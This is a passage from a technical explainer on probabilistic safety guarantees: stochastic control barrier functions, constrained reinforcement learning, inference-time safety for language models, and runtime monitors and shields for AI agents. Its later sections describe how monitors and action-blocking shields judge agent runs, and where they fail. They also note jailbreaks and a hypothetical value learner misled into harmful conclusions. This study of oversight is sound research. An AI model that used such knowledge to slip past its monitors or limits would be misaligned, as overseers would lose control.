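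They list five papers that used the false guarantee, on subjects such as networks of cooperating agents and robots with uncertain position estimates. Vahs and Tumova wrote two of the five, and their 2025 paper with Han instead uses a corrected condition from So and colleagues. In *Author's Reply to 'Comment(s) on "Control barrier functions for stochastic systems"'*, published in the same journal as the original paper, Clark (2025) agrees that the theorem is incorrect.

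### The repair

Clark's 2020 paper also contained a theorem about reciprocal barriers, which are functions B, such as 1/h, that go to infinity as the system approaches the boundary. The theorem requires the average rate of change of B to be at most α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The original proof used the same faulty induction, but the theorem is true. So and colleagues prove it by another method, and Clark's reply also gives a corrected proof.

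If h has an upper limit, the condition works for much the same reason as the termination rule of McIver and colleagues. α(h) then also has an upper limit, c, so the probability that B reaches a high level K by time t is at most (B₀ + ct)/K, where B₀ is its starting value. This bound goes to zero as K grows. B would have to pass every K to reach the boundary, so the probability that it does so by time t is zero.

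With B = 1/h, the condition in terms of h becomes

μ ≥ s²/h − h²α(h),

where s is the strength of the noise in h. The new term s²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero. With noise of strength 1, the controller has to push the robot away from the wall at about 10 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away, and at about 100 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre away.

A push that grows without limit is not enough by itself, because it also has to grow fast enough. So and colleagues study pushes for which μ/s² = γ/hᵖ. If p is less than 1 and the noise does not fade away, the system reaches the boundary with positive probability. If p is greater than 1, or if p = 1 and γ is at least 1/2, it almost surely never does. The table applies this to a robot that starts 1 metre from a wall, with noise of strength 1:

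| Average speed away from the wall at distance h | Speed at 1 centimetre (m/s) | Probability of ever hitting the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/√h | 10 | 0.09 |
| 1/(4h) | 25 | 1 |
| 1/(2h) | 50 | 0 |
| 1/h | 100 | 0 |

(The push 1/√h does better than 1/(4h) because it is stronger at a distance, so it drives most runs away for good.)

Even the push 1/h gives only an almost-sure guarantee. Suppose that by time t, the noise has moved the robot towards the wall by 3(1 − √(1−t)) metres in total. The push has then moved it back by 2(1 − √(1−t)) metres, so the robot is √(1−t) metres from the wall and reaches it after one second. Brownian motion has a positive probability of staying within any given positive distance of this noise path, so it is reasonable to call the run possible, even though the runs that hit the wall have a total probability of zero.

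### Motors and brakes have limits

With the push 1/h, a robot that starts 1 metre from the wall comes within a distance a of it with probability a. The controller therefore has to command a speed of at least 100 metres per second in one run in 100, and at least 1,000 metres per second in one run in 1,000. The highest speed it commands during a run has an infinite expected value. If the motor cannot exceed 100 metres per second, about 1 run in 420 hits the wall. If the limit is 10 metres per second, about 1 run in 42 does.

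These probabilities stay small over unlimited time only because the push eventually drives the robot away for good. Suppose instead that the robot has to stay in a room, its speed is limited, and noise acts on it in every direction. Then, from any point in the room, its chance of hitting a wall within the next second is at least some fixed positive number, so it eventually hits a wall with probability one.

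Abi Jaber, Bouchard and Illand (2016), in *Stochastic invariance of closed sets with non-Lipschitz coefficients*, prove that a system can stay in a closed region with probability one only if no noise acts across the boundary. Gusts towards a wall must therefore fall to zero as the robot reaches it, though gusts parallel to the wall are harmless. This general result applies if the average motion and the noise vary continuously with the state and grow at most in proportion to its size.

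An unlimited motor would not solve the problem for a digital controller, because the controller acts in discrete steps and the noise in each step comes after it has chosen its command. If the noise can be arbitrarily large, as with a normal distribution, it can carry the robot out of the room from anywhere. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system then leaves the safe region in finite time with probability one.

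Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a car that has to keep its distance from a slower car ahead. They compared the reciprocal condition with a milder one that only requires μ ≥ 0, and ran 20 simulations for each case:

| Condition | Safe runs, unlimited control | Safe runs, limited braking |
|---|---|---|
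| Reciprocal barrier | 90% | 25% |
| μ ≥ 0 | 70% | 65% |

The reciprocal barrier should have kept every run safe under unlimited control. Some runs probably failed because the simulation advanced in half-millisecond steps. With only 20 runs per case, the percentages are rough, but the fall from 90% to 25% is too large to be chance. The controller required more braking force than the car had.

A designer therefore has to check that, in every state, some command within the motor's limits meets the barrier condition. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) criticises work that assumes this instead of checking it. Such work guarantees only that the system is safe if some controller keeps it safe.

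Nishimura and Hoshino also treat a controller with limited strength. They calculate that a robot starting at least 1 centimetre from the boundary stays safe for all time with probability at least 0.862, but this bound is valid only for a single approach to the boundary. Their proof covers the robot's motion only until it leaves a strip about 1 centimetre wide along the boundary, and ignores later returns to the strip. In their simulated example, an operator keeps steering towards the boundary, so the robot keeps coming back and eventually crosses it with probability one.

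### Guarantees for a limited time

The usual alternative is to bound the probability of leaving the safe region before some time T. Even Clark's zero-barrier condition provides such a bound. If h starts at h₀ and never exceeds c, the system stays safe until time T with probability at least (h₀/c)e⁻ᵀ. This bound is weak. When h₀ = c/2, it is 18% at T = 1 and 0.3% at T = 5.

Mestres and colleagues instead require h to stay at or above a fixed fraction of its current value in each step with probability at least 1 − δ. The system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. To guarantee 99% safety over 1,000 steps, δ can be at most about 1 in 100,000. If the controller takes 1,000 steps per second, the same guarantee for an hour requires a δ of about 1 in 360 million. An engineer has to know a lot about the extremes of the noise to verify a value that small.

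Bounds of this kind can be close to the true probability over short periods. In an example from *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), the method guarantees that a system avoids an obstacle for 50 steps with probability at least 0.96. Of 500 simulated runs, 6 hit the obstacle, so 98.8% were safe.

If a robot estimates its position from imperfect sensors, the bound has to cover two risks. The estimate of h may fall below a chosen margin, or it may look safe when the true h is already negative. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) bounds each risk and adds the two bounds, and notes that the total inevitably becomes looser over longer periods.

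Most of these methods give only sufficient conditions, so a system may be safe enough even if no certificate of the required form exists. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, closes this gap for systems in which noise acts in every direction and the safe region is bounded with a smooth boundary. If the probability of leaving the safe region before time T is strictly below ε for every allowed starting point, there is a polynomial certificate proving that it is at most ε. When polynomials also describe the system and its safe region, a computer search through increasing degrees will eventually find such a certificate, under standard algebraic assumptions. The theorem does not limit the degree, though, so a search that has found nothing so far does not show that the system is unsafe.

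## Constraints in reinforcement learning: on average, with high probability, almost surely

The controllers in the previous section rely on a model of the system. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually starts without one and learns a policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. To make the agent safe, a designer can assign each step a safety cost, a non-negative number that measures how harmful or dangerous the step is, and limit the total cost of a run. This total is random, so the limit can mean several things.

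### Five constraints

Let cₜ be the safety cost at step t, C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … the total cost of a run, and d the cost budget. The main constraints are:

- Average cost: E[C] ≤ d.
- High probability, also called a chance constraint: Pr(C > d) ≤ δ.
- Conditional value at risk: CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. For α = 0.95, this is the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. In general, CVaR_α(C) is the smallest value of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/(1 − α) over all numbers ν.
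- Almost surely within budget: Pr(C ≤ d) = 1.
- Almost surely within limits at every step: Pr(cₜ ≤ ξₜ) = 1 for every t, where ξₜ is the limit for step t.

If a policy stays within budget almost surely, the average cost of its worst runs is also within budget, so it meets the CVaR constraint for every α. The CVaR constraint implies the average constraint, because the average cost of the worst runs is at least the average cost of all runs. It also implies the chance constraint with δ = 1 − α. With α = 0.95, for example, if more than 5% of runs cost more than d, the average cost of the worst 5% is also more than d, which violates the CVaR constraint.

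Neither of the two weakest constraints implies the other, because a chance constraint does not limit how much the failing runs cost, and an average constraint does not limit how many runs exceed the budget. For example, a policy can exceed a budget of 1 on 99% of runs and still satisfy the average constraint. If it costs 1.01 on those runs and 0 on the rest, its average cost is 0.9999.

The last constraint concerns single steps. It implies an almost-sure budget if the limits ξₜ add up to at most d.

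### Two policies with the same average cost

Suppose policy A costs 1 on every run, while policy B costs 0 on 99% of runs and 100 on the other 1%. The budget is 1.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of exceeding the budget | 0 | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 1 | 20 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 100 |
| Within budget almost surely? | yes | no |

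Both policies meet the average constraint, but only A meets the almost-sure one. B may even look safer in a short test, since it has an 82% chance of incurring no cost in any of 20 runs.

The average cost limits how often high-cost runs can occur. Runs that cost at least a contribute at least a · Pr(C ≥ a) to the average, and the other runs cannot lower it because costs are never negative. Therefore Pr(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C]/a, which is Markov's inequality. With an average cost of 1, at most 1% of runs can cost 100 or more. Policy B reaches this limit exactly, so the average alone cannot give a tighter bound. When a equals the budget, the inequality gives only the trivial bound of one.

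With a budget of zero, the average constraint and the almost-sure constraint are equivalent. If E[C] = 0, Markov's inequality gives Pr(C ≥ a) = 0 for every a > 0, so C is zero with probability one. A chance constraint with δ > 0 is still weaker, since it allows a share δ of runs to have a positive cost. The equivalence requires the true average to be zero, and an average of zero over test runs is not enough, as policy B shows.

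Average constraints are popular because they are easy to train with. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the Lagrangian method can add λ times the safety cost to the task cost and minimise the total with any standard algorithm. It raises λ while the average safety cost is above the budget and lowers it otherwise. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose a version that steers a language model while it writes, as an alternative to hand-tuned penalties.

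Training with an average constraint can produce policies like B. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum. Agents trained with two common average-constraint methods learned to incur little safety cost from some starting positions and a lot from others. They met the constraint on average, but the safety cost of single runs varied widely.

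### Turning an average into a chance constraint

If the safety cost counts failures, a strict average budget can guarantee a small failure probability. Suppose each step in an unsafe state costs 1 and every other step costs 0, and let C be the total cost of a run. A run with any unsafe step costs at least 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of such a run is at most E[C]. With an average budget of δ, a run is therefore safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

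A low probability of failure does not imply a low average cost. If a robot falls in 1% of runs and then lies on the ground for 200 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, its average cost is 2. A designer who bounds the average cost to guarantee a fall probability of at most 1% therefore has to impose a much stricter requirement than the 1% limit itself.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this method to train a humanoid robot and a drone. Their theory also covers the chance constraint itself, but training on it directly tended to stall, possibly because the signal is so sparse. Each run shows only whether it was safe throughout, whereas a cost that counts unsafe steps gives more information.

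In training, they also discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below one. This works better in practice but weakens the guarantee, because late failures count for less. For the 500-step episodes (practice runs) in the humanoid experiments, a γ of 0.99 would raise their formula's bound on the failure probability from δ to about 30δ. A smaller budget can make up for this.

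### Why the agent has to remember what it has spent

A policy needs different information under an almost-sure budget than under an average one. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) shows this with an agent that can go left or right. Going left earns a reward of 1, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. Going right ends the run. If the agent may do at most five units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right.

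A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, because the state is the same every time. If it goes left with positive probability, it could go left six times in a row. The only such policy that almost surely stays within the budget is "always go right", which earns no reward.

If the constraint limits average damage to 5, the agent needs no memory. It can go left with probability 5/6 each time, so that damage and reward both average 5. But the damage then exceeds 5 in 33% of runs and 20 in about 2%. The policy that counts earns the same average reward and never does more than 5 units of damage.

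Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state. They also calculate, for each state s and action a, the smallest budget k*(s, a) with which the agent can take that action and still stay within budget almost surely:

k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage(s, a, s′) + min over actions a′ of k*(s′, a′)]

Here damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the step can do damage and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts with zero everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until nothing changes. A policy is safe if and only if it never takes an action whose k* exceeds the remaining budget.

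The formula depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. This fits the earlier result about safety properties. Costs are never negative, so a run that exceeds its budget can't get back under it. "Total cost stays within budget" is therefore a safety property, and in a discrete model, a policy that satisfies it with probability one satisfies it on every run.

An agent without a model has to discover the possible transitions by trying actions. Castellano and colleagues assume that every possible transition has probability at least μ. The probability of not seeing a given transition in N tries is then at most (1 − μ)ᴺ, so with enough tries the agent has seen all of them with confidence 1 − δ. With 100 states, 10 actions, μ = 1/100 and δ = 1/100, about 1,700 tries of each action in each state are enough. With μ = 10⁻⁹, the number rises to about 17 billion.

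If the agent has found every transition, its policy stays within budget with probability one. The probability that it has found every transition is at least 1 − δ, but this bound depends on an assumed value of μ that the data cannot confirm.

### Sauté RL

Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") applies the idea of a remembered budget to robots and other systems with continuous states. Sootla and colleagues change the environment in which the agent learns, so the learning algorithm itself can stay the same:

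1. Add a variable z to the state, with starting value d. It represents the remaining budget.
2. After each step with safety cost c, replace z with (z − c)/γ, where γ is the discount factor for safety costs. Without discounting, γ = 1 and the update simply subtracts the cost.
3. Let the policy choose its action from both the ordinary state and z.
4. As long as z is at least zero, charge the agent the ordinary task cost. Once z is negative, charge a large penalty n at every step instead.
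5. Train the agent to minimise the total charge, without any separate constraint.

The second step divides by γ because later costs count for less, so the same remaining budget covers more of them. With a budget of 10 and γ = 0.9, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 per step has (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10 left after each step. It can continue forever without exceeding its discounted budget, while its undiscounted cost grows without limit. The Sauté RL experiments used γ = 1, which avoids this problem.

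By the main theorem, if the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite and an optimal policy has a finite expected cost, that policy stays within the budget almost surely. It also has the lowest expected task cost of all policies that do. The policy must stay within the budget almost surely because exceeding it with positive probability would make the expected cost infinite.

No computer can train with an infinite penalty, so the agent learns with a finite penalty n. A second theorem shows that as n grows, the optimal expected cost rises towards its value under an infinite penalty. The theorem requires technical conditions, such as bounded costs and transitions that vary continuously.

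With a finite penalty, the optimal policy may still take small risks. Suppose a shortcut saves 1 unit of task cost but makes the agent overspend in one run out of a million. If the penalty for overspending is 10,000, the risk adds only 0.01 to the average cost, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut.

More generally, let V be the expected task cost of the best policy that stays within budget almost surely, and suppose that every overspent run costs at least n. The optimal policy for penalty n then overspends with probability at most V/n, since its expected cost would otherwise be higher than V. This bound goes to zero as n grows but need not reach it, so a growing penalty by itself gives a limit-sure guarantee. (In a finite model with a fixed number of steps, some finite penalty is large enough, because there is a smallest positive probability with which a deterministic policy can overspend.)

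The experiments only partly followed this pattern. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs in this experiment were between 0 and 1.

On a simpler pendulum task, all test runs stayed within budget, and Sootla and colleagues describe the trained policies as safe with probability one. They tested each policy on 100 runs, which can support a low failure rate but not a rate of zero. In a harder task, where a simulated robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, a few runs exceeded the budget. Methods with average constraints exceeded it regularly. A CVaR constraint did better but still left a significant number of runs over budget.

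### Safety during training

A guarantee about the finished policy does not cover the runs in which the agent learns it. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. Their follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), starts with a strict budget and relaxes it gradually, tightening it again when the agent exceeds it. This reduced violations, but the researchers consider eliminating them next to impossible if the agent learns from experience alone, because it has to visit unsafe regions to find out where they are.

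*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists which methods come with a proof of safety during training. Only one of the methods that learn by acting under an average budget has such a proof, while all but one of the methods with a fixed almost-sure limit at every step have one. A limit on a single step is easier to enforce because the agent can check it before acting, whereas the total cost of a run also depends on everything the agent does later. An almost-sure budget can also be written as a limit on each step, since the agent stays within the budget if and only if no step costs more than what remains of it.

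*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called MASE. The agent estimates the safety cost of each action, with a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, all true costs lie within their margins. The agent takes only actions whose estimate plus margin is below the current limit. If no action qualifies, it makes an emergency stop, which returns it to a safe starting state, and receives a penalty so that it learns to avoid such situations. In the experiments, MASE never violated a constraint, even during training.

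MASE requires the constraint to hold almost surely but guarantees this only with high probability, because the agent has to learn the costs from data. The guarantee also depends on the emergency stop. A robot on a laboratory bench usually has one, but a drone in flight or an agent that has just sent a payment may not.

Mestres and colleagues instead apply the constraint to each policy the agent tries during training. Every update changes the policy in the direction that most improves its performance, while letting its safety margin shrink at most at a rate proportional to the margin. This is the barrier condition of the previous section, with the policy's safety margin in place of the robot's distance from a wall.

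If the first policy is safe, then with high probability, all policies up to the Kth update meet the constraint to within a tolerance that covers systematic errors in the estimates and the effect of using a limited number of practice runs. The guarantee therefore allows two kinds of failure. Training may produce a policy that misses the constraint by more than the tolerance, with a small probability that grows in proportion to K. Even if it doesn't, each policy may fail in a share of its runs slightly above δ.

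The theorem requires about 530 million practice runs per update for a network with 100,000 weights, assuming gradient estimates between −1 and 1, a sampling error of 0.1 and a failure probability of one in a million per update. Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments do not meet this requirement, and that the robots were safer in practice than the theory guarantees. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer violations than under a standard algorithm without the constraint. The trained policies then worked on the real humanoid and drone without further training.

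### Safety in the limit

Some theorems guarantee safety only in the long run. An agent is asymptotically safe with probability one if, almost surely, there is a time after which it never does anything unsafe. The definition does not limit what happens before that time.

Suppose an agent learns over many episodes and does something unsafe in episode k with probability 1/(k + 1)², independently of the other episodes. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent almost surely fails only finitely often, and is asymptotically safe. But the probability that it never fails is only 1/2, the same as for the language model with these stopping probabilities. Asymptotic safety is therefore of little use if the first failure is irreversible. If the failure probability were 1/(k + 1) instead, it would still approach zero, but the agent would almost surely fail infinitely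 often.

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen argues that it may be hard to prove much more than this. Cohen considers an agent that learns what humans value from observations, and assumes that it interprets evidence correctly. Some finite sequence of observations would presumably convince this agent that all humans would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so they have a positive probability of writing this sequence into it. The probability that the agent stays safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than one. It may still be asymptotically safe, because the share of flipped bits almost surely settles at a very low level, which a competent learner should handle.

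One commenter objected that a possible event can have probability zero. But Cohen's argument concerns a finite number of bits. If each bit can flip with positive probability and the flips are independent, any particular combination of flips also has positive probability.

Cohen calls the cosmic rays an acceptable risk and does not conclude that such an agent is too dangerous to build. Cohen asks in the post what designers should try to prove if lifetime safety with probability one is out of reach. Several replies suggest results for a finite time, for example that after T steps the agent is within ε of the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ. One reply describes an agent that hands over to a human adviser whenever it is not sure that an action is safe. That agent's performance guarantee also covers finite times, but it depends on assumptions about the adviser. The simplest version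 assumes that the adviser never makes an irreversible mistake.

### "Almost surely safe" language models

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the method of Sauté RL to text. Its system, InferenceGuard, guides a language model's choice of tokens without retraining the model. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and a separate cost model assigns safety costs to the text. InferenceGuard tracks the remaining safety budget and penalises answers that exceed it.

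The theorem is the same as for Sauté RL. If the penalty is infinite and some optimal policy has a finite expected cost, that policy stays within the budget almost surely. As before, the costs and transitions must meet technical conditions. Some answer to the prompt must also stay within the budget, as a polite refusal normally would. A further result shows that the policy can work with the language model's internal representation of the text instead of the text itself.

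For a language model, the theorem is weaker than it may seem. The next state is the old text plus the chosen token, so the only randomness is in the policy's choices. An exactly optimal policy could always write the best answer that fits the budget, and it would be surely safe. The hard part is finding that answer, because the number of possible texts is astronomical.

InferenceGuard searches for it by sampling several continuations from the language model, a block of tokens at a time. It scores them, keeps the best and repeats this until the answer is complete. If the cost model cannot score unfinished answers, a small trained network, the critic, predicts whether an answer will end up within budget. A continuation gets the penalty if the critic predicts that this is unlikely. If no sampled continuation is safe, the system bans the tokens it has just tried in those positions and samples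 again.

The theorem does not cover this procedure. The search may fail to draw a safe continuation. If 2% of a model's answers to some prompt are within budget, there is a 13% chance that 100 independent samples are all over budget. The critic may also misjudge an answer, and by the time the cost model scores the finished text, all remaining candidates may be over budget.

In tests published in 2025, the team ran InferenceGuard on prompts from a standard safety dataset and counted an answer as safe if its total cost was at most 10. With Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, 91.04% of answers were safe. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, 100% were. These were the highest safety rates among the methods compared. Lagrangian versions of the other methods often had a reasonable average cost, but all produced some answers with a cost above 10.

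With Alpaca-7B, about one answer in eleven exceeded the budget, so the deployed system was not almost surely safe. A single such answer would have shown this, because with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, every answer the system can give has a positive probability. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about the exact optimum, not the search.

The result for Beaver-7B-v3 is consistent with an almost-sure guarantee but does not establish one. The dataset has 3,400 test prompts, so the test could easily have missed a rare failure.

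Both figures also depend on the cost model, which guides the search and then scores the results. If it assigns a low cost to a harmful answer, the search may select that answer, and the test will count it as safe. The team had not yet extended its analysis to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training.

A sure guarantee is easy if the only aim is to stay within the budget as the cost model measures it. The software can hold back each answer until it is complete, compute its cost, and replace it with a fixed refusal of known low cost if it is over budget. Every answer that reaches the user is then within budget, however badly the search performs. However, users would see more refusals, and harmful answers that the cost model fails to detect would still get through.

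## What a runtime monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

A runtime monitor receives the steps of a run one at a time and outputs a verdict after each. Model checking examines every run of a model of the system, whereas a monitor examines a single run of the real system and can work without a model. A filter that checks a language model's answer before the user reads it can wait until the answer is complete, but an agent that books travel or maintains a server changes the world as it runs, so its monitor has to judge the run before it ends.

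### Satisfied, violated or undecided

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts on the part of the run seen so far:

- Satisfied: every continuation satisfies the specification. The beginning is then a "good prefix".
- Violated: no continuation satisfies the specification, so the beginning is a bad prefix.
- Undecided: some continuations satisfy the specification and others violate it.

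"Satisfied" and "violated" are final, because whatever follows a good prefix gives another good prefix, and likewise for bad ones.

A monitor checking "the agent never deletes the production database" reports a violation as soon as the agent deletes it. Until then it reports "undecided", however long the agent behaves well, because the next step might be a deletion. A monitor checking "the agent eventually succeeds" can report success but never failure, because the agent might still succeed later.

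For "every request is eventually answered", the monitor's verdict is "undecided" at every step of every run. It can never report that the property holds or that it is violated, because whatever has happened so far, the agent may still answer all open requests, and it may also receive a later request that it never answers.

Some specifications allow a verdict only at certain times. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses the form "p holds at the first step, and p holds infinitely often". If p fails at the first step, the monitor reports a violation immediately. If p holds, the monitor stays undecided forever. An "ugly prefix" is a beginning of a run from which no continuation leads to a final verdict. A specification is monitorable in the classical sense if it has no ugly prefixes, and weakly monitorable if at least one prefix is not ugly. "Never deletes" meets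 both definitions, the example with p meets only the weak one, and "every request is eventually answered" meets neither.

Bauer and colleagues found that monitors can get stuck at "undecided" for 43 of 97 specifications from a collection of common patterns (cited in Fischer, 2025, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*).

A deadline helps here too. If the agent must answer within ten seconds, the monitor can start a countdown at each request and report a violation if time runs out before the agent answers.

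### When the monitor has a model

A model of the system can rule out some continuations. In an example from Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, every run contains either an error or a harmless event, but not both, and nothing else goes wrong. Once a monitor with this model observes the harmless event, it can report that the property "no error ever occurs" is satisfied.

If the model is a Markov chain, the monitor can also ignore continuations whose total probability is zero. *Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) uses this rule for "eventually" specifications. With it, a monitor of the retry agent can report "satisfied" before the first try. That verdict is correct with probability one, although a run that violates the specification is still possible.

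With this rule, the monitor almost surely reaches a verdict if it can observe which state the chain is in, but it may never reach one if it observes only the system's outputs. Suppose again that in one deployment out of 1,000, the retry agent's password has expired. An agent with a valid password could also produce any number of errors in a row, so the verdict "never succeeds" would always have a positive probability of being wrong.

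*Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2016) therefore allows a small error probability ε. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when the first 20 tries all fail. This catches every expired password and gives a false alarm for about one valid password in a million. The paper shows that if two known chains can be told apart at all, the number of observations needed grows only in proportion to log(1/ε).

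A single run, however long, is not always enough for a monitor to tell two chains apart. Suppose two versions of a chatbot differ only in how often they open with "Hello", 60% of the time for one and 40% for the other. A conversation has only one opening, and the rest of the text gives no further evidence about which version is running.

### Fischer's monitor

Usually nobody has an exact chain for the system. Fischer's monitor works for an unknown chain with finitely many states if it can observe the full state at each step. It also needs a positive lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition.

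Suppose an agent can be "idle", "working" or "retrying", and that it has an open request in the last two states. The specification is "every request is eventually answered", and the run so far is: idle, working, idle, working, retrying, retrying, retrying. The monitor then does the following:

1. It builds the chain that makes this run most likely. This chain has only the states and transitions seen so far, with their observed frequencies as probabilities. "Working" has led once to "idle" and once to "retrying", so each gets probability 1/2. "Retrying" has led only to itself, so this transition gets probability 1.
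2. It finds the bottom component of the chain. There is only one, because the run is a single connected path. Here it is {retrying}.
3. It checks whether a run that visits every state of this component infinitely often satisfies the specification. Almost all runs of the likeliest chain do visit them infinitely often, so the specification has probability either zero or one in that chain. In the example, the agent would retry forever with an open request, so the verdict is "violated".
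4. It calculates a confidence score for the verdict.

If the run has not visited the current state before, the monitor reports "undecided", because the run does not yet show what can follow that state. In a finite chain, this can happen only finitely often.

The other verdicts can still change. If the agent now returns to "working", the bottom component grows to include all three states. An agent that keeps visiting "idle" keeps answering requests, so the verdict changes to "satisfied".

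The confidence score is a likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of the observed run in the likeliest chain by the highest probability that the run could have in any chain where the verdict might be wrong. Such a chain must have an exit from the bottom component that the run has not yet taken. Since the exit has probability at least p_min, each missed chance to take it makes that chain less plausible. If the run has left every state of the component at least m times, the ratio is at least

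(1/(1 − p_min))ᵐ.

For a ratio of 100, the run has to leave each state 44 times if p_min is 0.1, 459 times if it is 0.01 and about 4.6 million times if it is one in a million.

A ratio of 100 does not mean that the verdict has a 99% chance of being right. Suppose the agent is in a one-state loop that it leaves with probability p_min at each step. It has about a 1% chance of staying long enough to produce a ratio of 100. But if it has to pass through 100 such loops, it has about a 63% chance of staying that long in at least one, and the monitor would then report a wrong verdict with a ratio of 100.

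The method needs a positive p_min because an exit with a probability of, say, 10⁻¹⁵ hardly changes the probability of the observed run. If such exits were allowed, no run could give a ratio above 1. The lower bound therefore has to come from knowledge of the system's design.

Fischer proves that with probability one, the verdict is right from some point on and the ratio grows without limit. This guarantee is itself almost-sure and puts no bound on when that point comes. If the agent leaves "retrying" with probability 10⁻⁹ per step, the monitor will report "violated" for an average of a billion steps before changing its verdict.

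The verdict can also stay wrong forever on some runs, though their total probability is zero. For example, the agent might answer one request and then alternate between "working" and "retrying" without ever answering the next. The bottom component still contains "idle", so the monitor keeps reporting "satisfied", but the ratio stops growing because the agent no longer visits "idle".

Engineers can use the monitor in testing to end each run once the ratio reaches a chosen value. Fischer used this method in a small experiment to estimate the share of runs that satisfy a specification. When the chain's components were small, it was more accurate than giving every run the same number of steps, but it was less efficient when they were large.

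The monitor is harder to use on language-model agents. If the state includes all the text so far, no state ever repeats and the verdict is always "undecided". A coarser description makes states repeat. But Bauer and colleagues point out that seeing the same values twice does not show that the system can repeat the loop, because the rest of its state may have changed.

### Restarting until a run succeeds

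A monitor can also restart a system when its current run looks unlikely to satisfy the specification. Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues (2020) study such monitors in *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains*, assuming that a run satisfies the specification with some unknown positive probability. Their monitors then almost surely restart the system only finitely many times, and the run after the last restart satisfies the specification.

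For "always safe", the monitor restarts the system after each violation. For "eventually succeeds", it can stop the first run after one step, the next after two steps, and so on, until one succeeds. For specifications such as "every request is eventually answered", it looks at the bottom component of the run so far, as Fischer's monitor does.

A cautious monitor restarts as soon as this component violates the specification, which can abort many runs that would have turned out well. A bold monitor waits until the run has left each state in the component a certain number of times, and it raises this number with every new component to handle the problem of many loops in a row. If it aborts at most a fraction ε of good runs, it needs at most 1/(p(1 − ε)) restarts on average. On a Bluetooth model with p = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, this bound is 10, and the bold monitor averaged 6.6 restarts over five trials.

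The bold monitor needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities, but Esparza and colleagues also give a version that works without this bound by waiting longer after each restart. In some chains, the number of steps before the last restart grows exponentially with the number of states, even if the monitor is given the complete chain.

The guarantee covers only the run after the last restart. If the safety property is "never deletes the production database", the monitor restarts the agent only after the agent has deleted it. If each run has probability p = 0.2 of never deleting the database, an average of four runs delete it before one that never does. The operator usually can't tell that a restart was the last.

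The theorem also assumes that a restart returns the whole system to its starting state. Restarting an agent does not restore a deleted database or reverse a payment, so the method is best suited to simulations and isolated test environments, where a failed run wastes only time.

### Blocking actions in advance

A shield checks each action before it takes effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for agents that act through tool calls, such as commands to copy a file or send a message. The monitor intercepts each call, calculates the state the call would lead to, and checks that state against a policy. If the policy forbids the state, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.

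If the calculation is correct and only tool calls can change the state, no run ever enters a forbidden state, so the guarantee is sure, not just almost-sure. But a shield cannot make the agent succeed. If the agent keeps proposing forbidden actions, it stays safe but makes no progress.

A car keeps moving when its shield blocks a command, so the shield has to reject any action that could lead to a state from which no safe action remains.

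### Predicting violations with a learned chain

Looking ahead requires a model, and for language-model agents *ProbGuard* obtains one from recorded runs. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each possible combination of answers is a state.
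2. The software records runs of the agent, counts the transitions between states, and turns the counts into a Markov chain.
3. During a new run, it uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards.
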